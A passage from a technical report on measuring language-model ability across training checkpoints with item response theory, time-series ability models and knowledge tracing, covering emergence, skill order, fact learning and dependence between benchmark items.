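They attribute the failures to items that are too similar in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. But this can't be the whole explanation, because fifty items of equal difficulty are ideal for measuring a checkpoint whose ability matches them. Information per item was low at every ability on BoolQ and HellaSwag, which suggests that their items also discriminate weakly between these models.

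Truong and colleagues regard this as a property of the benchmarks. The Fluid Benchmarking results suggest otherwise, because HellaSwag had the lowest noise and the highest rank correlation (0.98) of the six benchmarks tested. That study followed larger AI models through most of their training, and they improved a great deal. The scaling study had to detect differences between AI models of the same size trained on different data. HellaSwag may be good enough to track large improvements but too noisy to detect those differences.

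Truong and colleagues also split each benchmark into an easy set and a hard set, estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy set alone, and used it to predict the curve on the hard set. They did the same with two sets of science questions, using ARC Easy to predict the curve on ARC Challenge. The abilities estimated on these two sets correlate at 0.99. In their examples, the predicted curves followed the measured ones closely.

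This works only because other AI models had already answered the hard items during calibration. Truong and colleagues accept that the method is limited to established benchmarks and that item difficulties may change with the test setup. They also say that when a benchmark already has smooth probability scores, as MMLU does, calibration may not be worth the effort for someone who only needs the overall score.

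They tried the same approach on repeated attempts at a question by the same AI model. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.1, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. Estimating p from the model's ability and the question's difficulty gave more accurate curves than using the raw success rate from 50 attempts. This part of the study covered only 12 AI models and 120 questions.

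### Letting ability follow a time process

With a time process, each checkpoint's estimate also uses earlier checkpoints and often later ones. Suppose the last checkpoint had an estimated ability of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2, and the next one's answers alone give 1.5 with a standard error of 0.3. The combined estimate for the new checkpoint is 1.18 if the random change between checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 1.38 if that standard deviation is 0.5. Assuming small changes gives a smoother curve but may flatten a real jump.

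Education researchers developed these processes for students. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013), in *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing*, followed 1,983 students in Mississippi who took computerized reading tests at irregular intervals over two years. Their equation adds expected growth to the random walk:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + c(1 − ρθₜ₋₁)Δ + wₜ

Here c is the student's growth rate, Δ is the time since the last test, and ρ slows the growth as ability rises. With c = 0.2, ρ = 0.25 and Δ = 1, a student with an ability of 1 gains 0.15 on average, a student with an ability of 3 gains only 0.05, and growth stops at an ability of 4. The random change wₜ has a variance proportional to Δ. For a training run, Δ could be the amount of text processed since the last checkpoint.

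Wang and colleagues also added a term for each day and each test, because a tired student does worse on every question that day. Similarly, if a checkpoint often formats its answers in a way the grader rejects, all its scores drop together. Without an extra term, the random walk would show this as a loss of ability followed by a recovery.

A Gaussian process instead specifies how strongly the abilities at any two times are related. A common choice makes the correlation between times s and t

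exp(−(s − t)² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ sets how quickly it fades. If ℓ is 10 billion tokens of training text, checkpoints 10 billion tokens apart have a correlation of 0.61, and checkpoints 30 billion apart have almost none. This gives smooth curves and handles uneven spacing. A changepoint process assumes the opposite kind of path. In its simplest form, ability is θ = m₁ before some time τ and θ = m₂ afterwards, and the analyst estimates all three numbers from the answers.

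When several training runs use the same recipe, they can share information. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Bayesian Item Response Model with Decomposition (D-BIRD)*, split each student's ability into a trend common to the whole class and a personal deviation:

θᵢₜ = μₜ + βᵢₜ

Both parts follow random walks. In simulations with 150 students and ten items per session, the typical error was 0.46 with the common trend, compared with 0.51 and 0.52 for two versions without it. Some advantage was expected because the simulated students shared a common trend. For AI models, μₜ could describe the usual course of training, and a large βᵢₜ would identify a run that departed from it.

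Whichever process analysts choose, they must trade off testing a few checkpoints thoroughly against testing many briefly. In their measurement roadmap, published in April 2026, Truong and colleagues simulated this trade-off with 90 items and a Gaussian process. Using 15 items at each of six times recovered the shape of the curve better than using 30 items at each of three, although each estimate was less precise. The roadmap listed fitting this kind of process to real training checkpoints as a next step, so its usefulness for AI models is less well established than that of the other two procedures.

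### Why neighboring checkpoints are not independent

Two neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same AI model. If one has learned a factual error from its training data, the next one probably has too, and both will miss the same items. An analysis that treats their results as independent counts much of the same evidence twice.

Treating checkpoints from one run as independent can severely understate the error in item calibration. Suppose 80 checkpoints from one run answer an item, and the differences between their actual and expected results correlate at 0.5. They give as much information about the item's average difference as 80 / (1 + 79 × 0.5), or about two, independent test-takers. An analyst who counts them as 80 will report a standard error less than a sixth of the correct size. Takayama and Shimizu warn that their standard errors assume independent AI models, and that related models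 violate this assumption. The 6,612 checkpoints in the scaling study came from only 350 combinations of size and data, and even those combinations had much in common.

For this reason, Fluid Benchmarking calibrated on at most one checkpoint per AI model. It also left out fine-tuned and merged versions, and relatives of the six language models chosen for testing. Truong and colleagues kept whole data mixtures out of calibration, which is much safer than splitting checkpoints at random between calibration and testing. With a random split, a measurement model could predict a checkpoint's answers well just from the answers of a neighboring checkpoint.

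A model that treats ability as a process over time allows for similar abilities at neighboring checkpoints, but it still assumes that the checkpoints' answers to a given item are unrelated once their abilities are known. If a run keeps missing the same 5 of 50 items for a reason other than low ability, averaging over ten checkpoints will smooth the ability curve without removing the error. An analyst who has several training runs can get more realistic margins of error by resampling whole runs rather than single checkpoints.

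### Change between tests and during a test

The roadmap distinguishes changes in ability between test sessions from changes during a session. Between sessions, ability changes through processes the evaluator doesn't see, such as further training: θₜ₊₁ = S(θₜ). During a session, ability can change in response to the test itself: θₜ₊₁ = L(θₜ, item, answer). For example, a student who sees the correct answer after each question may do better on the next one.

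When both happen, it may be impossible to tell from the answers alone how much each contributed. The roadmap suggests including some questions without feedback, varying the length of sessions and the gaps between them, or assuming that change between sessions is smooth. Evaluators can avoid this problem more easily with most AI models. A checkpoint's parameters stay fixed during a test, so starting a new conversation for every item prevents it from learning from earlier items. If the evaluator puts all the items in one conversation, or lets an agent keep notes, the AI model may improve during the test, and the result no longer describes the checkpoint alone.

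Ability can also fall between versions. The roadmap gives estimates from a safety benchmark for four versions of GPT-3.5, the AI model behind the original ChatGPT.

| Version | Estimated safety ability |
| --- | --- |
| January 2023 | −0.63 |
| March 2023 | 0.79 |
| June 2023 | 0.99 |
| November 2023 | 0.02 |

Under the Rasch formula, the drop of 0.97 after June would lower the chance of a safe answer from 73% to 51% on an item whose difficulty is one unit below the June version's ability. Anyone relying on the June result would have missed the drop. But the roadmap gives no margins of error for the four estimates. Safety scores can also largely reflect how readily an AI model refuses, so the drop may only mean that OpenAI made GPT-3.5 refuse fewer requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

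### When steady growth looks sudden

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and then did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps result from how the tasks are scored. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, all-or-nothing scores can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

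Item response theory shows how this can happen. Suppose a task requires ten steps in a row, each with a difficulty of 0, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the task is σ(θ)¹⁰. The last column describes a four-option question that requires the same ten steps, where an AI model guesses if it makes a mistake.

| Ability | One step | All ten steps | Four-option question |
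| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 4% | 28% |
| 2 | 88% | 28% | 46% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% | 71% |
| 4 | 98% | 83% | 88% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but success on the whole task stays close to zero and then climbs quickly. On a test of 50 such tasks, a model with an ability of 0 would almost certainly solve none, and one with an ability of 1 would solve about two. If the next model tested has an ability of 3, it will solve about 31, and the jump will look sudden partly because nobody tested a model in between.

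This shows that scores can rise suddenly without a sudden rise in ability. The calculation is based on the assumption that ability rose steadily, so it isn't evidence that this happened in any particular case. A jump in ability from 1 to 3 between two checkpoints would also raise the score from 4% to 62%.

A well-known objection to the scoring explanation comes from checkpoint data. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained AI models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exams and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. For the exams, they also measured the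 probability of the correct option, a continuous score, and found the same threshold.

Their result rules out the simplest version of the scoring explanation, in which the jump comes only from marking each answer right or wrong. But the AI model could still be improving steadily at the steps behind the answer, because a continuous score for the final answer doesn't measure progress on those steps. In the last column of the table, the average probability of the correct option would also stay near 25% and then rise, since the model can't favor the right option until it gets through all ten steps.

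Some continuous scores have the opposite fault and give credit for progress that doesn't matter. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, and the jumps in performance became smooth. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that this score treats 2724 as nearly correct when the right answer is 9724. An AI model could improve steadily on such a measure and still be useless for arithmetic.

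Chance differences between training runs also make capability curves harder to interpret. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small AI models of the same size that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. At many sizes, their scores for adding longer numbers fell into a high group and a low group. With only one run per size, a curve can jump simply because the larger model happened to fall in the high group. The scoring method alone doesn't easily explain the two groups, though strict scoring can exaggerate a modest difference.

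Some evidence of abrupt change also comes from measures other than test scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same point in training, which is hard to attribute to right-or-wrong marking. But this doesn't establish that any tested ability changed at that point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, notes that internal and behavioral changes need not happen together.

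The debate is therefore more about particular abilities than about emergence in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump remains with other scores, subsets of items and prompts, and whether a mechanism inside the AI model explains it. With checkpoints, an analyst can also test the individual steps of a task. If success on single steps rises from 73% to 95% over 20 checkpoints, the jump on the full task probably comes from combining the steps. If the same rise happens between two neighboring checkpoints, and again in a second training run, the ability itself probably changed quickly.

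Even then, a single ability curve may be too coarse. If an AI model learns 50 skills abruptly but at different times, their average will rise smoothly. To detect the abrupt changes, an analyst has to follow each skill separately.

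## Using knowledge tracing to study when skills emerge

Knowledge tracing follows each skill separately, so it could in principle detect abrupt changes that a single ability curve averages away. Its classic form, Bayesian knowledge tracing, assumes that a learner either has a skill or lacks it, and updates the probability of mastery after every answer.

Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model. Mastery is hidden because the analyst sees only the answers. "Markov" refers to the assumption that a learner's chance of acquiring the skill next depends only on whether they have it now, not on how they got there. Each skill has four parameters: the initial probability of mastery, the slip probability s, the guess probability g, and the learning rate T, which is the probability of acquiring the skill after an item. If p is the probability of mastery before an answer, Bayes' rule gives the probability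 q after it:

right answer: q = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]

wrong answer: q = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]

The learner may then acquire the skill from the item, so the probability of mastery before the next item is

q + (1 − q)T

Suppose p is 0.30, s is 0.10, g is 0.25 and T is 0.10. A right answer gives q = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.175) = 0.61, and the learning step raises this to 0.65.

| Answer | After the answer | After the learning step | Chance of getting the next item right |
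| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 0.61 | 0.65 | 67% |
| Wrong | 0.05 | 0.15 | 35% |

After a wrong answer, most of the final 0.15 comes from the assumed learning rate rather than the learner's performance. A high learning rate can affect the estimate more than the answers do. *BEAGLE* (2026), which simulates students, uses an initial probability of 0.10 and a learning rate of 0.25, and counts a skill as mastered once its probability reaches 0.70. With those values, four learning steps would take a skill past the threshold even with no answers observed. An analyst who wants to know when a skill emerged therefore has to estimate the learning rate from data, usually by maximum likelihood, and check how much the result depends on it.

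### Deep knowledge tracing

Deep knowledge tracing, which Piech and colleagues introduced in 2015, replaces the four parameters with a neural network. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes it as a recurrent network applied to a sequence of exercises and responses. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes what it has read:

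hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, exerciseₜ, answerₜ)

The network then converts hₜ into a probability of success on each exercise the student might get next. Training adjusts the network to match these probabilities to the recorded answers as closely as possible. The network can learn patterns that the classic method rules out, for example that practice with fractions also helps with ratios.

According to *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), deep knowledge tracing predicted answers better than the classic method, but with a more complex model. The deep model is also harder to interpret, because a single number in its hidden state has no definite meaning, unlike a mastery probability of 0.65 in the classic method. A second training run may also produce different hidden-state numbers that give the same predictions. Truong and colleagues add that these networks lose calibrated uncertainty, so their probabilities may be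 overconfident or underconfident.

This is a serious loss for studying emergence, because the analyst wants to know what changed and when, not just whether the next answer will be right. Self-attentive knowledge tracing, a later method, partly helps by showing which earlier exercises most influenced a prediction. But an exercise can help predict an answer without requiring the same skill.

Deep methods also need many learners. *Next Token Knowledge Tracing* (Norris, Gal and Bulathwela, 2025) compared several deep methods on 1.9 million answers from 39,873 students, while a study of checkpoints may have ten training runs. Testing more checkpoints from each run doesn't make up the difference, because neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same AI model.

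### Why a checkpoint is not a student

Knowledge tracing applies the learning step after every answer because a student can learn from the item just answered. Testing doesn't change a checkpoint's weights, so the checkpoint learns nothing between items. If the analyst applies the learning step after each answer anyway, the result depends on the order of the items, which is arbitrary for a checkpoint. With the parameters in the first example, a right answer followed by a wrong one gives a mastery probability of 0.28, while a wrong answer followed by a right one gives 0.45. The analyst should instead update on all of a checkpoint's answers, then apply the learning step once before the next checkpoint. The same two answers then give 0.17 before the learning step and 0.25 after it.

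An evaluator can also ask a checkpoint hundreds of items at once, which no tutor can do with a student. With 400 items on one skill, the measured accuracy has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, so the evaluator can plot it directly without a knowledge tracing model. Knowledge tracing is more useful when there are many skills and only a few items for each, because it combines evidence from several checkpoints.

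Practice is different too. A student's record contains both the practice and the test, since each item serves as both. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, the practice is the training data, and the test record says nothing about how much of it was relevant. One remedy is to let the learning rate depend on x, the amount of relevant text since the last checkpoint:

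T = 1 − exp(−kx)

If x is in billions of tokens and k is 0.1, a billion relevant tokens give a learning rate of about 0.10, and ten billion give 0.63.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is closer to the classroom because an AI model practices by attempting problems, as a student does. A grader marks the attempts, and the training program changes the model's weights in response.

Finally, AI models can lose skills, while the classic method assumes that learners never forget. Suppose one checkpoint gets 9 of 10 items right and the next gets 2 of 10, with the same slip, guess and learning values and a 50% prior chance that the first checkpoint has the skill. Under the classic method, if the first checkpoint had the skill, the second must have it too, which its low score makes unlikely. The method therefore gives only a 2% chance that the first checkpoint had the skill, which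 would mean its nine right answers were probably lucky guesses. If the analyst allows a 5% chance of losing the skill between checkpoints, the probability that the first one had it rises above 99%.

### Partial mastery

Assuming only two states causes problems even within one checkpoint. Suppose a checkpoint answers 50 items on a skill, again with slip and guess probabilities of 0.10 and 0.25 and even prior odds.

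| Right answers out of 50 | Accuracy | Probability of mastery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 58% | 0.006 |
| 30 | 60% | 0.13 |
| 31 | 62% | 0.81 |
| 32 | 64% | 0.99 |

Changing one answer from wrong to right multiplies the odds of mastery by 27, so three more right answers raise the estimated probability of mastery from near 0 to near 1. But the accuracies have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so all four results are compatible with the same underlying success rate.

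Neither state fits this checkpoint's 30 right answers. A learner with the skill should get about 45 items right, and a learner without it about 12 or 13. The probability of exactly 30 right answers is about 2 in 100 million with mastery and 13 in 100 million without it, and the method only compares these two probabilities, even though both are tiny. An analyst who plotted the mastery probability over training would see a sudden jump even if accuracy rose slowly and steadily. The jump would come from the measurement model, much as all-or-nothing scoring can make steady growth look sudden.

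Estimating the slip and guess probabilities from the data would change the threshold but not eliminate it. Dividing the probability into bands, as *BEAGLE* does with "unknown", "partial" and "mastered", doesn't help either, because the middle band represents uncertainty about whether the student has the skill, not partial mastery of it.

### Direct applications

Preprint searches turn up no study that fits Bayesian or deep knowledge tracing to a language model's answers at successive pretraining checkpoints. Truong and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the infrastructure for tracking AI models' ability over time exists but is almost never used.

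Many papers combine knowledge tracing with language models, but most study students. Norris and colleagues, for example, trained Llama models to predict whether a student would answer the next mathematics question correctly. *A Systematic Review of Knowledge Tracing and Large Language Models in Education* (2024) lists three roles for language models in this field, all involving human learners: addressing general problems, improving particular tracing methods, and doing the tracing themselves.

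The most similar work is in reinforcement learning, where knowledge tracing's assumptions fit best. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used a hidden Markov model to choose training problems. An AI model learns little from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail, so the researchers wanted to find partly solved problems without first running the model on every candidate. They gave each problem three possible states: no attempts correct, some correct, or all correct.

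For each problem, the method counts past moves between states. Suppose a problem in the "some correct" state has moved to "none correct" once, stayed in "some correct" three times, and moved to "all correct" twice. The problem then has a 17% chance of moving to "none correct" next, a 50% chance of staying, and a 33% chance of moving to "all correct". Because the AI model keeps changing, the method gradually returns old counts to their starting values. It then trains the model on the problems most likely to be in the "some correct" state. Mao and colleagues report that this matched or beat a method that filters problems by running many more attempts.

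Their version allows backward moves, so an AI model can lose the ability to solve a problem. But it has no slip or guess parameters, since it treats the observed result as the true state, so some apparent changes are due to chance. If the AI model has a constant 90% chance of success on each attempt and makes eight attempts per test, all eight succeed 43% of the time. The problem will then seem to change state between about half of all pairs of consecutive tests, although the model's ability has not changed. This may not matter much for choosing problems, but it would matter for dating when a skill emerges. The method also tracks each problem separately, with no skill connecting them.

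*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) treats the success rate on each problem as an unknown number between 0 and 1, rather than using discrete states, and updates the estimate by Bayes' rule. This is one way to represent partial mastery.

*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) fits a hidden Markov model to training checkpoints, using 14 statistics of the weights, such as their average size, rather than test answers. In 40 runs of a small network learning to add numbers modulo 113, some runs went straight from the starting state to the successful one, while slower runs passed through one or two states in between. On CIFAR-100, a set of labeled images, all 40 runs followed the same path. Discrete states can thus summarize differences between training runs, but they have no built-in connection to particular skills,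 so an analyst would still need test results to say what a network had learned in each state.

### The order in which skills emerge

Knowledge tracing would be more useful for AI models if they acquired skills in a predictable order, because progress on one skill would then help predict progress on another. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that skills emerge in a stable order and that composite skills emerge after their parts. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "running", and 38 composite tasks, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of several models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint with accuracy above 80%.

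Skills emerged in a similar order across AI models. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, then word forms, translation, and finally the harder and composite tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Other definitions of emergence, compared on 36 pairs, gave different results.

| A task emerges when accuracy reaches | Average correlation | Lowest correlation |
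| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80% for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Half of the AI model's own best accuracy | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the AI model's own best accuracy | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds because a weak AI model can reach a relative threshold without being able to do the task. If its best accuracy is 6%, for example, it passes the third test at 3%. That seems a fair reason to discount the lower figures, but the 0.81 also has a problem, because the researchers ranked all the tasks that an AI model never learned as tied for last. If two AI models learned the same half of the tasks in unrelated orders and never learned the other half, their orders would still correlate at about 0.86. The average of 0.81 is therefore better evidence that AI models find the same tasks hard than that they learn the others in the same order. A correlation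 restricted to tasks that both AI models learned would measure how similar the order is.

A stable order also doesn't require separate skills. If one general ability rises during training and each task has a fixed difficulty, every AI model will pass 80% on easier tasks before harder ones. Item response theory with one ability would predict this.

The evidence on composite tasks is mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in 3 it emerged before both. Even the 54 cases are weak evidence that learning the composite depended on learning the parts first. If two steps each succeed 85% of the time, independently, the composite succeeds only 72% of the time, so it will usually pass the threshold later simply because the errors compound.

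The exceptions may also come from how the tasks are written. The three strongest all involve finding a first letter. In the study's examples, the simple task gives a whole sentence and the composite task gives a single word, so finding the letter may be harder on its own than as part of the composite.

### Predicting a held-out learning curve

Liu and colleagues also used the accuracy curves of other tasks to predict how accuracy on a composite task changed during training. For each task, they recorded the AI model's internal activity on prompts it answered correctly and averaged it into a list of numbers called a function vector. To predict accuracy on a held-out task, they combined the accuracies of the other tasks at each checkpoint, giving most weight to tasks with similar vectors. Across 26 composite tasks, the average R² was 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the AI model, and the average error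 was 7 to 20 percentage points.

R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it ignores whether a prediction is too high or low overall and whether its rises and falls are the right size. With the largest AI model, leaving composite tasks out of the prediction raised R² from 0.84 to 0.86, even though the average error grew from 10 to 24 points. Rising curves also correlate whatever caused them to rise. For example, a straight line has an R² of 0.75 with a curve that stays at 0 for half of training and then jumps to 1. The average errors are more informative, and they suggest that similar internal activity helps to predict a curve when other composite tasks are available.

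This method reconstructs a past curve rather than forecasting a new one. It needs the other tasks' accuracies at the same checkpoint, and it can build a function vector only if the AI model already gets some of the held-out task's prompts right. An evaluator could use it to avoid testing every task at every old checkpoint, but not to predict that a missing skill is about to appear.

### Facts that appear in one format but not another

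Knowledge tracing assumes that different items can measure the same skill. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this assumption for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". They asked 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B about 230 facts, each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

If an AI model stored each fact once, a fact that had appeared in one format should be available in any other format the model could handle. The researchers counted a format as working once the model reliably retrieved at least 25% of the facts in that format. They then checked whether each fact appeared in the new format by the expected checkpoint. The fact had not appeared by then in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, or in 50.3% of cases for a version with 32 billion parameters.

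Some of these failures may be short delays or near misses, since a fact counts as present only when its average score passes 0.6. A format that works for a quarter of the facts may also still be developing. But in a separate test that doesn't rely on a cut-off, particular combinations of fact and format explained 23% of the variation in the final 7-billion-parameter AI model's scores, beyond the general difficulty of each fact and each format. Facts that first appeared in formats where the AI model had to produce the answer generally appeared in other formats as well, but the reverse was less reliable.

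A Q-matrix with one entry for "knows the capital of France" would miss differences between question formats. If an evaluator switched from multiple choice to open questions halfway through training, a tracing method's estimates could wrongly show forgetting. Evaluators need to test each skill with the same mix of formats at every checkpoint or adjust for each format separately.

### What determines when facts appear

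In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on invented biographies so they could control exactly how often each person appeared. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested recall with sentences the models had not seen in training.

Learning had three phases. The AI model first learned how common each answer was, for example which birthplaces occurred most often. Its performance then plateaued while it had still learned almost nothing about individuals. After the plateau, it gradually learned each person's attributes. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

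During the plateau, the AI model was developing the attention patterns it needed to connect a name with an attribute. Attention is the mechanism that lets an AI model use information from earlier words. When the researchers gave a new AI model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. This is better evidence of a prerequisite than the order in which skills emerge, because the researchers changed the supposed prerequisite and observed the effect.

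The experiment also contradicts the assumption that the rate of learning depends only on the amount of relevant text, because the same biography has little lasting effect before the attention patterns form and much more afterwards. Showing the model some people's biographies more often than others' shortened the plateau but slowed the learning of facts about the rarer people. Training first on a small group of people and then on everyone increased the model's total knowledge at the end of training.

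The AI models could also lose facts quickly. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training only on biographies of new people, performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the AI model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies reduced the final loss but not the initial drop. The AI models had about 44 million parameters and were trained on a single kind of data, so the timings won't carry over to large language models. The loss of old facts is still enough reason to reject a tracing method that assumes no forgetting.

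### A tracing method for checkpoints

A suitable version would give each skill k a graded ability θ at checkpoint t, instead of a yes-or-no state. It could use the 2PL formula for the answers and the following equation for change:

θₖₜ = θₖ,ₜ₋₁ + vₖ × xₖₜ × rₖ,ₜ₋₁ − fₖ + wₖₜ

Here x is the amount of relevant training text since the last checkpoint, in billions of tokens, and v is the ability gained per billion tokens when all prerequisites are in place. Readiness, r, is the product of the success rates on the prerequisites. The term f is the expected loss of ability between checkpoints, and w is a random change that can be positive or negative. Each format would have its own item difficulties.

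Suppose the skill is translating a French word into English and writing it in capitals. The AI model's ability at this skill is −2, v is 0.5, f is 0.1, and the next stretch of training contains 2 billion relevant tokens. If the model succeeds at 50% of plain translations and 90% of capitalizations, readiness is 0.45 and the expected ability rises to −1.65. On an item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the chance of success rises from 12% to 16%. If the model also succeeded at 90% of plain translations, readiness would be 0.81 and the chance of success would rise to 22%.

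Truong and colleagues describe a 2013 method for students that combines the two traditions by using the 2PL in place of a fixed initial probability of mastery. The hardest part for AI models would be measuring exposure. An analyst would need access to the training data and a rule for deciding which text is relevant to a skill such as writing in capitals. If the mixture of data stays constant, exposure to every skill rises in step with training time, and further testing cannot separate their effects. The analyst would need runs that used different mixtures or presented the data in a different order.

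With so many parameters, the method could easily fit past curves without explaining them. It should have to predict later checkpoints, and whole training runs left out of the fit, better than these simpler methods:

- **The last score.** Each skill stays where it was at the previous checkpoint.
- **One general ability.** A single ability rises over training, and every item keeps a fixed difficulty.
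- **Separate smooth curves.** Each skill follows its own random walk, without prerequisites or data exposure.
- **An earlier run.** Each skill follows the curve it had in a previous run, adjusted for the new run's overall speed.

The comparison should use the average error in percentage points or the probability given to the actual answers, because any two rising curves tend to correlate highly. The differences may be small compared with the noise. With a fresh random sample of 50 items per skill each time and a true accuracy of 60%, two measured scores differ by about 8 points on average by chance. Asking the same items at every checkpoint would reduce this noise.

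If the full method predicts best, the analyst should fit it again with the prerequisites shuffled among skills. If the predictions are just as good, the prerequisites contributed nothing. The most direct test of a prerequisite is to change the training data. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work treats one skill as a prerequisite for another if training on the first reduces the data needed to learn the second. Researchers could train two small AI models that differ only in how much translation data they see early on, then compare how much further training each needs to learn the composite task.

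## Checking the assumptions behind an ability estimate

Fitting software outputs an ability and a standard error even when the measurement model's assumptions are false, so the analyst has to test the assumptions separately. The main things to check are dependence between items, differences between families of AI models, memorized items, faulty items and test conditions. An estimate can also be wrong if calibration used too few AI models or an unusual distribution of them, if results were reported selectively, or if the measurement model leaves out a second ability. Earlier sections give the remedies for these problems.

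### Dependence between items

Local independence means that, once we know an AI model's ability, its answer to one item doesn't help us predict its answer to another. The calculations in this report rely on this assumption whenever they multiply the probabilities of separate answers or add up the information from separate items. Items about a shared passage often break it, because an AI model that misreads the passage will probably miss several of them. Near-copies of a question also break it.

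Suppose a test has ten passages with ten questions each, and results on the same passage correlate at 0.3. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision:

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 27

The 9 is the number of other questions on the same passage. If an AI model scores 70%, the standard error is 8.8 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points for 100 unrelated questions.

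*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the effect on real benchmarks using clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group of questions. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error / ordinary error | Effective number of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
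| MGSM (math problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

These figures apply to a benchmark's average score. Results are correlated partly because some passages and problems are hard for every AI model, and a measurement model that estimates each item's difficulty already accounts for that. The standard error of an ability estimate should therefore be less distorted than the table suggests, but it will still be too small if results remain correlated after adjusting for ability and difficulty.

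The right grouping depends on what the analyst wants to claim. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 AI models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 answers from each AI model as independent, the ranking looked almost certain. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, many intervals overlapped, and any of three AI models could have ranked fourth. The first analysis supports a claim about these particular questions, but a claim about knowledge in general needs the second, because a different choice of subjects could have changed the order.

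Analysts use a statistic called Q3 to look for unexpected dependence between items. They first calculate a residual for each answer by subtracting the predicted chance of success from the actual score, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An AI model with a 70% chance on an item has a residual of 0.3 if it succeeds and −0.7 if it fails. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across all the AI models.

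*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found average Q3 values close to zero on the benchmarks it checked, with about 1% of item pairs above 0.20 on ARC and HellaSwag, and concludes that local independence holds reasonably well. The average is weak evidence for this, because fitting sets each AI model's ability so that its positive and negative residuals roughly cancel, which pushes the average Q3 towards zero whether or not the items are independent. The share of pairs above 0.20 is more informative, but how to interpret it depends on the number of AI models. With 100 models, about 2% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.20 by chance, and with 1,000 almost none would.

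*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which applies these methods to grading criteria, sets the cut-off in a better way. It simulates answers that satisfy local independence exactly, runs the same analysis on them, and chooses the cut-off that 5% of the simulated item pairs exceed. If many more than 5% of the real pairs exceed it, the items are dependent.

Dependence also arises when AI models make the same errors, for example because they learned the same misconception from the same web pages. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested six possible structures of ability on more than 4,000 AI models from a public leaderboard. Some pairs of items remained correlated under all six. The paper attributes this to shared behaviors unrelated to what the benchmarks were meant to measure, but does not identify them. These correlations are compatible with the Q3 result,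 since 1% of the pairs in a 1,000-item benchmark is about 5,000 pairs.

Many of the 4,000 entries were also fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Like neighboring checkpoints, they provide much less independent evidence about an item than the same number of unrelated models would.

For dependent items, the simplest remedy is to keep one of each set of near-copies and treat each passage as a single item with a score from 0 to 10. The analyst can also keep the questions separate and add a term to the formula:

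σ(a(θ − b + u))

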